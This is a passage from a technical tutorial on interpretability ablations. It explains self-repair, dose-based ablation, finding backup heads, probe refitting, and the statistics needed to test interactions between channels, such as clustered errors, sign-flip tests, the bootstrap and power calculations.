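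Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to single MLP neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

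### Every ablation as a dose

A researcher who compares only the intact and ablated states can't tell whether a later component switches on after the ablation or responds in proportion to the change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

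Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint and contrast are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

A researcher can set the neuron to any point on the line through the two activations by choosing a number $\lambda$, the dose, and writing in the value

$$v = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this gives $m - \Delta/2 = a(x)$, the intact activation. At $\lambda = -1$ it gives $a(x')$, so the intervention is a counterfactual ablation. At $\lambda = 0$ the neuron sits at the midpoint, which favours neither answer. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose of any replacement value:

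$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Zero ablation therefore has a dose of $2m/\Delta$, and mean ablation has a dose of $2(m - \bar a)/\Delta$, where $\bar a$ is the average activation. In an invented example, $\bar a$ is 4.4:

| Statement | $a(x)$ | $a(x')$ | $m$ | $\Delta$ | Dose of zero | Dose of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, true | 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 | +0.2 |
| Pair 1, false | 2 | 6 | 4 | +4 | +2 | −0.2 |
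| Pair 2, true | 5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | −0.4 | −24 | −2 |

Zeroing this neuron does not make it neutral. In pair 1, zeroing moves the neuron's activation on the true statement past its normal activation on the false one, and it doubles the neuron's normal signal on the false statement. Setting the neuron to its mean is nearly neutral for pair 1 but not for pair 2, where the activations on the true and false statements are so close that even a modest distance between the mean and their midpoint is large by comparison.

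Real neurons behaved similarly. When the data contained equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation gave an average dose near zero, but the dose on individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from the same statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement has the same answer.

### A line from intact to swapped

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of each model respond to the dose. They studied single neurons and other fixed directions in the weights, chosen because their outputs raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. The score was the average logit of the correct answer words minus the average logit of the wrong ones.

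To measure the contribution of a later direction $r$, they held the core at dose $\lambda$ and replaced $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the score is $E_r(\lambda)$. It is positive if $r$ supports the correct answer and negative if $r$ opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

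The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$'s contribution depends on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call $r$ a relay if the slope is positive and a counterweight if it is negative.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has $\text{own}_r = -0.393$ and $\gamma_r = -0.398$. On the fitted line, its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 with the core at the midpoint (the neutral ablation), and about zero after a full swap. The neuron opposes the correct answer in the intact model and opposes it less after the neutral ablation. A researcher who compared only these two conditions would see the contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron had started to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair of this kind is the weakening of an opposition already present in the intact model.

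The core can influence 81 of the directions Ahmad and colleagues studied, and 68 of these had slopes reliably different from zero after correction for the number of tests. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but this ratio may reflect how the directions were chosen. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the linear law, although their criterion tests only whether the slope is non-zero, not whether the response is a straight line.

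A separate test provides the evidence for a straight line. Each line was fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the contributions were then measured at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and the median error was at most 9% of a direction's range of responses.

However, the new doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error, in units of the standard errors, so the responses bend slightly. Beyond a full swap, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

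Each point is also an average over about 500 pairs. If a neuron switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise almost in a straight line, so the smooth averages are weaker evidence against abrupt switching than they appear.

The weights give some independent support for a connection that exists before any intervention. The slope tended to be larger when the core's output direction more closely matched the input weights of a later direction, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicted the later direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific evidence for the slope.

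A counterweight can still support the correct answer in the intact model. One attention direction in Mistral-7B has a slope of −0.083 but an own contribution of 0.302, so overall it supports the correct answer by about 0.22. Only the part of its contribution that depends on the core opposes that answer.

### A check on GPT-2 and the limits of the law

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the names task in GPT-2 small, with two of the name-mover heads as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers of the known circuit followed the law when tested for curvature as well as slope, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, which normally suppresses the name the model is about to predict, had a slope of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest.

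Two heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining one, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response. When the researchers also controlled head 7 in layer 10, through which most of the core's signal reaches it, the response became nearly straight. This is a good test of the account, although they added the control only after seeing the exception.

The main evidence comes from one True/False task, measured at a single token, and this one circuit. Ahmad and colleagues present the law as the single explanation of self-repair, but they acknowledge in an appendix that their results do not rule out components that have almost no influence in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They also found that rescaling by the final normalisation layer explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda,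 because replacing an activation with its partner's value need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as deletion does.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

A backup that has no effect in the intact network can look exactly like a component that the output never depends on. Suppose the OR example had a third channel that also outputs 1 on dogs but has no connection to the later unit. On an image of a dog, channels 2 and 3 have the same activation, and neither changing one of them slightly nor removing it affects $y$. Their effects differ only after channel 1 is set to zero, because removing channel 2 then changes $y$.

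Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this difference into a search method. For a set $S$ of components that a researcher already knows about, they score every other component $u$ by

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ intact}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ is ablated. A component that matters equally in both states scores zero. The change in $u$'s effect includes every interaction between $u$ and members of $S$, so the method does not have to test each combination. It needs only two ablated networks per candidate, plus the intact network and the one without $S$.

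One method for finding backup heads was tested on the names task in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads then contributed more. The method ranked 141 candidate heads, including eight that earlier researchers had identified as backups. It separated those eight from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665.

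The comparison favours methods that use a second ablation, because the earlier researchers found the backups by ablating the name movers. A measure close to their original measure scored 0.971, but it requires knowing the two names, which Gong and colleagues' score does not use. Measures that used only the network without the name movers scored at most 0.767, so much of the gain comes from comparing the network with and without them.

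Two controls support the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change in output. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Holding the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model raised the original AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

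Another experiment tested whether the eight top-ranked heads do the repairing. After the name movers were ablated, these heads were held at their outputs from the intact network so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held fixed instead, though the result for random heads varied widely.

The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms. In 12 tests on four groups of heads, the rank correlation between the growth score and the repair each head performed was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

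### Removing a direction without removing the information

Redundant information may also be spread over many channels, with no identifiable backup. Researchers often train a linear probe to read a quantity from a layer, remove the direction the probe uses, and conclude from a small drop in accuracy that the network does not need the quantity. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this experiment does not test whether the network needs the quantity, because the layer still contains it after the direction is removed.

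Suppose a layer stores a binary value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered activations reads $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate but does not change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network could perform its task without $y$.

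Jiang tested this on small networks of five designs, each with 128 coordinates per layer. The networks learned to track the parity of a string of bits, a sequence of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

Jiang then repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its direction, until no probe beat guessing or 100 directions were gone. Removing all these directions from the running network showed that the small effects of single removals had been misleading. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above guessing by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

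A Mamba model trained on parity gave a more meaningful null result. Mamba models update a running state instead of using attention. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the network still solved the task. Solving it therefore did not require a linearly readable copy of the parity at that layer.

The method has limits. In many networks, probes still do better than chance after 100 directions have been removed, and a network may still encode a quantity nonlinearly when no linear probe can read it. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions also did severe damage, so Jiang compared the effects at 32 directions instead.

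### Comparing the explanations

The studies describe four ways in which a useful channel can have a small ablation effect, and each calls for a different test.

| Explanation | What happens after the ablation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A copy exists elsewhere | The copy stays the same and is still enough | Train a new probe, or ablate the copy too |
| A backup responds | A later component supports the answer more strongly | Hold that component at its intact output |
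| Opposition is released | A later component opposes the answer less | Measure its contribution at several doses, including the intact state |
| Normalisation rescales | The remaining signal is amplified | Hold the normalisation factor fixed |

A head could be both a backup and a counterweight. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant, but these heads already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and their contribution rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed. A head with a positive contribution and a negative slope would behave this way. Gong and colleagues also found that the response grew gradually as they ablated more name movers, which fits a fixed slope better than a sudden switch.

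The studies differ on how much the backups matter. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups' contributions rose by 1.11. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, moving the core to its midpoint would raise the contributions of the five backup heads that follow the law by about 0.31 in total, compared with 0.89 for the suppressing head. But Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two and measured total effects, so we can't tell from these figures which response is larger.

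None of these studies tested convolutional networks. Copies and backups can exist in any network architecture, but it is unknown how often convolutional channels have them.

### What to do after a null result

A researcher who finds almost no effect should first check that the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, and that the channel is active on the test inputs. If both are true, further tests can look for redundancy:

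1. Repeat the ablation with a different type of replacement value. If matched pairs are available, calculate the dose on each pair, since an average near zero can hide large doses in both directions.
2. Hold any normalisation factors that depend on the current input at their intact values, and measure the effect again.
3. Train a new probe on the layer with the channel ablated. If it can still read the feature, the ablation has not tested whether the network needs that feature.
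4. Keep the channel ablated and ablate each of the other channels in turn. Those whose effects grow most are candidate backups.
5. Ablate the channel and its candidate backups together on new inputs, and compare the damage with that from matched random sets that also include the channel.

In a layer of 64 channels, the fourth step takes 63 more ablations, or 126 if the researcher has not already measured the effect of ablating each of the other channels alone. The step can still miss a backup if any one of three channels is enough, because ablating two of them has no effect. An effect appears only when all three are ablated.

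## Testing an interaction over hundreds of trials

The interaction between two channels combines four average scores, each of which would change with different trials. So even if the channels don't interact, the measured interaction will rarely be exactly zero. To tell whether it is larger than chance would produce, a researcher needs its standard error, which depends on how they collected the trials.

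### Four runs on every trial

In a paired design, the researcher runs all four versions of the network (intact, A ablated, B ablated, and both ablated) on every trial. The four scores on trial $i$ give one interaction value,

$$D_i = m_{A,i} + m_{B,i} - m_{0,i} - m_{AB,i}.$$

This is the earlier formula for $I(A,B)$, rearranged and applied to a single trial, so the mean of the $D_i$ is the interaction. We can then use any test for whether a mean differs from zero on these values.

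The four runs should share every random choice. In all four, the agent should start from the same square of the same maze and choose its actions with the same random seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random numbers. Under resample ablation, the run without A and the run without both should take A's replacement value from the same other input. Sharing a seed helps less once the agent's paths diverge, because the same random number then affects moves from different squares.

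Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the benefit of pairing when two language models answer the same $n$ questions. The variance of their average difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \mathrm{Var}(s_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2)}{n},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two models' scores on a question. The covariance is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both. With equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller gives the saving as a third, but the formula gives a half.)

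In an invented example, an agent attempts 400 mazes in all four versions:

| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 352 solved (88%) | 320 solved (80%) |
| A ablated | 336 solved (84%) | 256 solved (64%) |

Ablating A alone costs 4 percentage points, ablating B alone costs 8, and ablating both costs 24. The interaction is therefore +12 points, or 0.12. Each score is 0 or 1, so $D_i$ is always a whole number between −2 and 2:

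| $D_i$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mazes | 8 | 70 | 200 | 110 | 12 |

These values have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the mazes are independent, the standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{400} = 0.04$. The $t$ statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is $0.12/0.04 = 3.0$. This gives $p \approx 0.003$ and a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.20.

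Four unrelated runs with the same solve rates would give a standard deviation of 0.79, so pairing does not improve precision in this example. It helps more when some mazes are so hard that all four versions fail them, or so easy that all four solve them, because $D_i$ is zero for those mazes.

### Significant in one condition but not in the other

An ablation can have a significant effect in one condition and not in another even when the two effects don't differ significantly. Researchers who test the conditions separately sometimes miss this and conclude that the effects differ. In a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Andrew Gelman compares an effect of 25 with an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is significant ($p = 0.012$) and the smaller one is not. But their difference is 15, with a standard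 error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Hal Stern (2006) later published the argument as a paper.

Even very different p-values may not indicate a real difference. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Their estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If both have the same sign, they differ by 1.53 standard errors of a single experiment, or about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

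The mistake can also hide an interaction. Suppose an ablation has an effect of +15 in one condition and −15 in the other, each with a standard error of 10. Neither effect is significant ($p = 0.13$), but the difference of 30 is ($p = 0.03$).

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. Researchers had reason to compare two effects in 157 of them. They tested the difference in 78 articles, and in the other 79 they instead compared significance levels at least once. In one of the review's invented examples, damage to one brain region significantly impairs spatial memory, while damage to two neighbouring regions does not. Claiming a specific role for the first region requires comparing the effects of the lesions directly, and the same applies to the effects of ablating channels.

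Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, make a similar comparison with neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. They selected neurons that respond mostly to particular languages and split them into two sets, those selected for both normal and word-shuffled text and those selected only for normal text. They zeroed each set and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of text get worse. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's.

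| Language | Selected for both | Matched random neurons | Selected for normal text only | Matched random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Hindi | 2.79 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

In their main text, Verma and colleagues report that the neurons selected for both kinds of text had significantly different effects from random neurons, and contrast this with the much weaker effects of the other set. They cite no test that compares the two sets directly. The gap in Hindi is probably wide enough to pass one, but the gap in English is much smaller. A direct test would calculate each set's effect relative to its random control on every text, subtract one from the other, and test whether the mean difference is zero.

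This kind of pairing is impossible when the two conditions use unrelated trials, such as photographs of dogs and photographs of cats. The researcher can still pair the intact and ablated runs on each photograph, which gives an average effect and a standard error for each condition. The standard error of the interaction is then $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$, as in Gelman's example.

### Forty templates instead of 400 mazes

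Suppose the 400 mazes came from 40 templates, each a wall layout used for ten mazes with different start and goal positions. If two channels interact strongly in one maze from a template, they will probably do so in the other nine, so the ten values of $D_i$ partly repeat one another.

If $m$ values each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their sum is

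$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

If the $m$ values from a template were independent, the variance of their sum would be $m\sigma^2$. A correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies this variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten mazes per template and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The standard error rises from 0.04 to $0.04 \times \sqrt{2.8} \approx 0.067$, and $t$ falls from 3.0 to 1.8. With 40 templates, $p \approx 0.08$ and the 95% interval is −0.02 to 0.26, so the interaction is no longer significant. The estimate from the 400 mazes is about as precise as one from 143 independent mazes.

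Treating repeated measurements of the same unit as independent is known as pseudo-replication. When every template has the same number of mazes, averaging the $D_i$ within each template and analysing the 40 averages avoids it. Their standard deviation here is 0.423, and $0.423/\sqrt{40}$ is again 0.067. For templates of unequal size, Miller recommends the clustered standard error. Applied to interactions, it is

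$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i \in k}(D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2},$$

where $k$ runs over the templates and $\bar{D}$ is the overall mean. If the deviations within a template tend to have the same sign, they add up before squaring and increase the standard error. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel.

The adjustment can be large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for language models on three tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. These ratios are for a single model's scores. Interactions could be less correlated because the subtraction removes shared difficulty,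 so a researcher should estimate the correlation from the $D_i$ themselves.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. In the maze example, the standard error of 0.04 is 40% smaller than 0.067.

Adding more mazes to the same 40 templates could not reduce the standard error below $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.2/40} \approx 0.057$, no matter how many were added. Using 400 templates with one maze each would reduce it to 0.04.

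Repeating each maze with new random seeds causes the same problem. Five seeds would produce 2,000 values of $D_i$, but from only 400 mazes and 40 templates. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers to a given question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise, so the standard error for a claim about mazes in general must also include the variation between templates.

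### The sign-flip permutation test

A sign-flip test estimates how often chance would produce a mean as large as the observed one, without assuming that the values follow a normal distribution:

1. Average the $D_i$ within each template, and record the mean of the 40 averages, here 0.12.
2. Toss a coin for each template. On heads, reverse the sign of its average.
3. Record the new mean of the 40 values.
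4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N$ random means, for example 9,999.
5. Count the random means at least as far from zero as 0.12, in either direction. If there are $b$ of them, $p = (b+1)/(N+1)$.

In the maze example, this gives a p-value of about 0.08. Flipping the sign of each maze separately would give about 0.004, because the test would then treat the mazes as independent.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same test and checks every possible sign pattern when there are 12 items or fewer. The test cannot give a low p-value with very few units. Five templates have $2^5 = 32$ sign patterns, and at least two of these are always as extreme as the result: the observed pattern and the same pattern with every sign flipped. The p-value is therefore at least 2/32 = 0.0625, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six templates.

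The test assumes that positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely under the null hypothesis. This is reasonable for a single ablation that has no effect, because the intact and ablated scores are then equally likely to be swapped. The assumption is less certain for an interaction, because even if the effects of two channels add, so that $m_A + m_B$ and $m_0 + m_{AB}$ have the same average, the two sums can have differently shaped distributions.

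Suppose $D_i$ is 0.9 on one trial in ten and −0.1 on the others, so the true mean is zero. In a sample of 20 independent trials, there is a 12% chance that every value is −0.1. Only two of about a million sign patterns are then as extreme as the result, so the test gives $p \approx 0.000002$ even though the true average interaction is zero. The problem largely disappears with hundreds of independent units, because their mean is close to normally distributed even if the individual values are skewed.

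The sign-flip test tests the mean interaction on the scale the researcher used to score the trials, here percentage points. It requires paired trials. If the trials in the two conditions are unrelated, the researcher can instead shuffle the condition labels among the single-trial ablation effects.

### The bootstrap over templates

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval by imitating the collection of new data. The researcher draws units of replication from the sample at random, here templates:

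1. Draw 40 templates from the original 40 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all ten mazes from each drawn template, with all four scores for each maze.
3. Calculate the interaction from these scores.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the maze example, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.25. If the researcher drew single mazes instead, it would be 0.04 to 0.20, which wrongly excludes zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

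Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, since the clustered standard error is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple standard error, such as an interaction measured in log-odds. To calculate this interaction, the researcher can convert the four solve rates to log-odds in step 3. In the maze example, the log-odds are 1.99 for the intact agent, 1.66 without A, 1.39 without B and 0.58 without both, so the interaction is 0.48. The bootstrap can give an interval for the interaction in either solve rates or log-odds.

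Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few templates. Five templates allow only 126 different bootstrap samples, and none of them includes a template outside the original five. The bootstrap can also miss rare effects. If $D_i$ were zero on all 400 mazes, every bootstrap sample would also give zero, so the interval would have no width. But if two channels interact on one maze in 300, there is about a 26% chance that 400 independent mazes would include no such case.

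### A mixed-effects logistic model

A third method models the probability of success on each run. Let $a$ be 1 if the researcher has ablated A and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ in the same way for B. For template $k$, a mixed-effects logistic model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_A a + \beta_B b + \beta_{AB}\,ab + u_k + w_k\,ab.$$

The $\beta$ terms are the same for every template. The random effects $u_k$ and $w_k$ let templates differ in difficulty and in the strength of the interaction. The software estimates how much these effects vary, usually assuming they are normally distributed. A fuller model also lets the single effects of A and B vary between templates and adds a random effect for each maze.

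A researcher tests whether $\beta_{AB}$ differs from zero. $\beta_{AB}$ and $I(A,B)$ have opposite signs because the model predicts success, while $I(A,B)$ measures lost performance. If the researcher ignored all differences between templates and mazes, the maze example would give $\beta_{AB} = -0.48$.

Leaving out $w_k$ brings back pseudo-replication. The difficulty term $u_k$ is the same in all four runs, so it cancels out of the interaction in log-odds and can't account for templates in which the channels interact more strongly than usual. A model with $u_k$ alone therefore treats the mazes in a template as independent evidence about the interaction and gives too small a standard error.

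The model's estimate of an effect in log-odds also differs from one calculated from overall solve rates. Suppose the intact agent's log-odds of success are +2 on half the templates and −2 on the rest, and an ablation lowers them by 2 on every template. The overall solve rate falls from 50% to 26%, a drop of only 1.05 in log-odds. The model estimates the drop of 2 within each template, while a bootstrap of the overall rates estimates the drop of 1.05.

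The model can fail if one of the four versions solves every maze or none, because the log-odds are then infinite. With few templates, the estimated variation in $w_k$ may be zero even though the templates differ, which has the same effect as leaving $w_k$ out. The researcher should check this estimate before trusting the standard error.

### McNemar's test

For one ablation scored as success or failure, McNemar's test is simpler and uses only the trials on which the outcome changes. Let $b$ be the number of trials that the intact network solves and the ablated one fails, and $c$ the number for which the reverse is true. The exact version of the test treats each change as a fair coin toss. It gave the earlier p-value of 0.007 for a split of 24 to 8.

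With many changed trials, researchers often compare

$$\frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

with a chi-squared distribution. Chandrahas uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 changed trials. The exact version is the same as a sign-flip test on values of 1, 0 and −1, so it also requires independent trials. It is not suitable for an interaction, which involves four outcomes per trial.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used McNemar's test on neurons that other researchers had linked to false answers by language models. To identify the neurons, Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from neuron activity whether a model would answer a question correctly. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B each have 348,160 neurons. The classifier selected nine in Gemma for general trivia questions (TriviaQA) and seven in MedGemma for biomedical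 questions (BioASQ). The team then set these neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, on 500 questions per condition with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Intact | Neurons zeroed | Neurons doubled | Random neurons | p-value, intact against zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% | < 0.001 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 0.026 |

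The BioASQ p-value is hard to explain if the test used 500 questions. A fall of 0.9 percentage points is 4.5 answers, so the ablation caused a net loss of four or five correct answers. If exactly five answers changed, all from right to wrong, the exact p-value would be $2/32 = 0.0625$. If more answers changed, the additional gains and losses would have to cancel, which would raise the p-value.

Pooling the five seeds could explain the p-value of 0.026. With 2,500 answers, the net loss is about 23. If about 60 answers became wrong and 37 became right, the p-value would be close to 0.026. The TriviaQA result is also easier to explain with pooling. Its fall of 2.4 points is a net loss of 12 answers out of 500 in a single seed, and the exact p-value would then be below 0.001 only if no answers had improved.

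But the researchers may have obtained these p-values without pooling the seeds. The chi-squared approximation without the −1 continuity correction gives 0.025 for five changes in the same direction, and a single seed may have had a larger effect than the average. Cavus and colleagues do not say how they combined the seeds. *How It Works*, the documentation for the first author's related software library hprobes, describes the intervention but not the seeds or McNemar's test.

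Pooling would matter most if the seeds reused the same questions, and the TriviaQA results suggest that they did. With accuracy near 50%, scores on fresh sets of 500 questions would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The reported plus-minus figures are only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is surprisingly small even if they are standard errors over five seeds.

In the most extreme case, each affected BioASQ question would change the same way on all five seeds. The split of 60 to 37 would then represent about 12 questions to 7, with $p = 0.36$. The true p-value could be anywhere between these extremes. Averaging each question's score over the seeds and testing the 500 differences would avoid the problem.

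Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effects exceed those of random neurons from the same layers, but they report no direct test of this either. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 1.4 points below the intact model's with the random neurons and 2.4 points below with the selected ones, a difference of one point, or five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, accuracy with the random neurons was 1.8 points above the intact model's, twice the size of the 0.9-point fall they attribute to the selected neurons. Testing hundreds of random sets would show how unusual a fall of that size is.

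The neurons could be important despite the small effects, because other neurons may carry the same information. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron outside their set.

### How many trials an interaction needs

Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. If $V$ is the variance of one trial's value and $\delta$ is the effect to detect, then $\delta = 2.80\sqrt{V/n}$, so

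$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose each of the four runs has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A single ablation effect is the difference between two runs, so $V = 2\sigma^2$. An interaction combines four runs, so $V = 4\sigma^2$ and the experiment needs twice as many trials to detect an effect of the same size. Halving the effect multiplies the number of trials by four, so an interaction half as large as a single effect needs eight times as many. With $\sigma^2 = 0.16$, the variance for a solve rate of 80%, the numbers are:

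| Effect to detect | $V$ | Independent trials for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Single effect of 12 points | 0.32 | 175 |
| Interaction of 12 points | 0.64 | 349 |
| Interaction of 6 points | 0.64 | 1,396 |

With ten mazes per template and a correlation of 0.2, detecting an interaction of 12 points takes about 98 templates, or 980 mazes. The 40 templates in the example have 80% power only for interactions of about 19 points or more, so their nonsignificant result is weak evidence against an interaction of 12 points.

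The rule that an interaction needs twice the trials depends on the noise being independent, and it can be far off for paired runs of a deterministic network. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment on the GPT-2 names circuit, the 95% interval was ±0.14 for the effect of ablating the circuit but only ±0.08 for its interaction with the other heads. A pilot experiment can estimate $V$ directly from the $D_i$.

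If the runs are noisy, repeating each trial can help. When the true interaction varies between trials with variance $\omega^2$, and the researcher repeats all four runs $K$ times with new seeds,

$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{4\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Repetition reduces only the second term. Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models, with an example of 198 questions and one answer per question. Increasing this to ten answers per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. (Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5, using the variance from the miscalculation mentioned earlier.)

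Always choosing the most probable answer removes the randomness, but it is not a good substitute for repeated runs. In another of Miller's examples, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Always choosing the likelier answer removes the run noise but increases the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, but repetition can no longer reduce it.

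### Measuring size and showing that an interaction is absent

An interaction can have a low p-value and still be small. With 40,000 independent mazes and the same standard deviation, an interaction of only 1.2 points would also give $t = 3.0$. Comparing the interaction with the single effects is a better way to judge its importance. In the maze example, ablating A alone reduces performance by 4 points and ablating B alone reduces it by 8, so an interaction of 12 points doubles the expected damage from ablating both. That would be substantial if the estimate were accurate, but the clustered interval runs from about −2 to 26 points.

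Supporting the claim that an interaction is absent requires an equivalence test, because a high p-value may only mean that the experiment was too small to find the interaction. The researcher chooses a bound, before seeing the results, below which an interaction would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

Suppose another pair of channels, tested on 400 independent mazes, has a mean interaction of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.04, and the bound is 0.10. The researcher runs two one-sided tests:

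- For the null hypothesis that the true interaction is −0.10 or lower, the estimate is $0.11/0.04 = 2.75$ standard errors above that limit, so $p \approx 0.003$.
- For the null hypothesis that it is 0.10 or higher, the estimate is $0.09/0.04 = 2.25$ standard errors below the limit, so $p \approx 0.012$.

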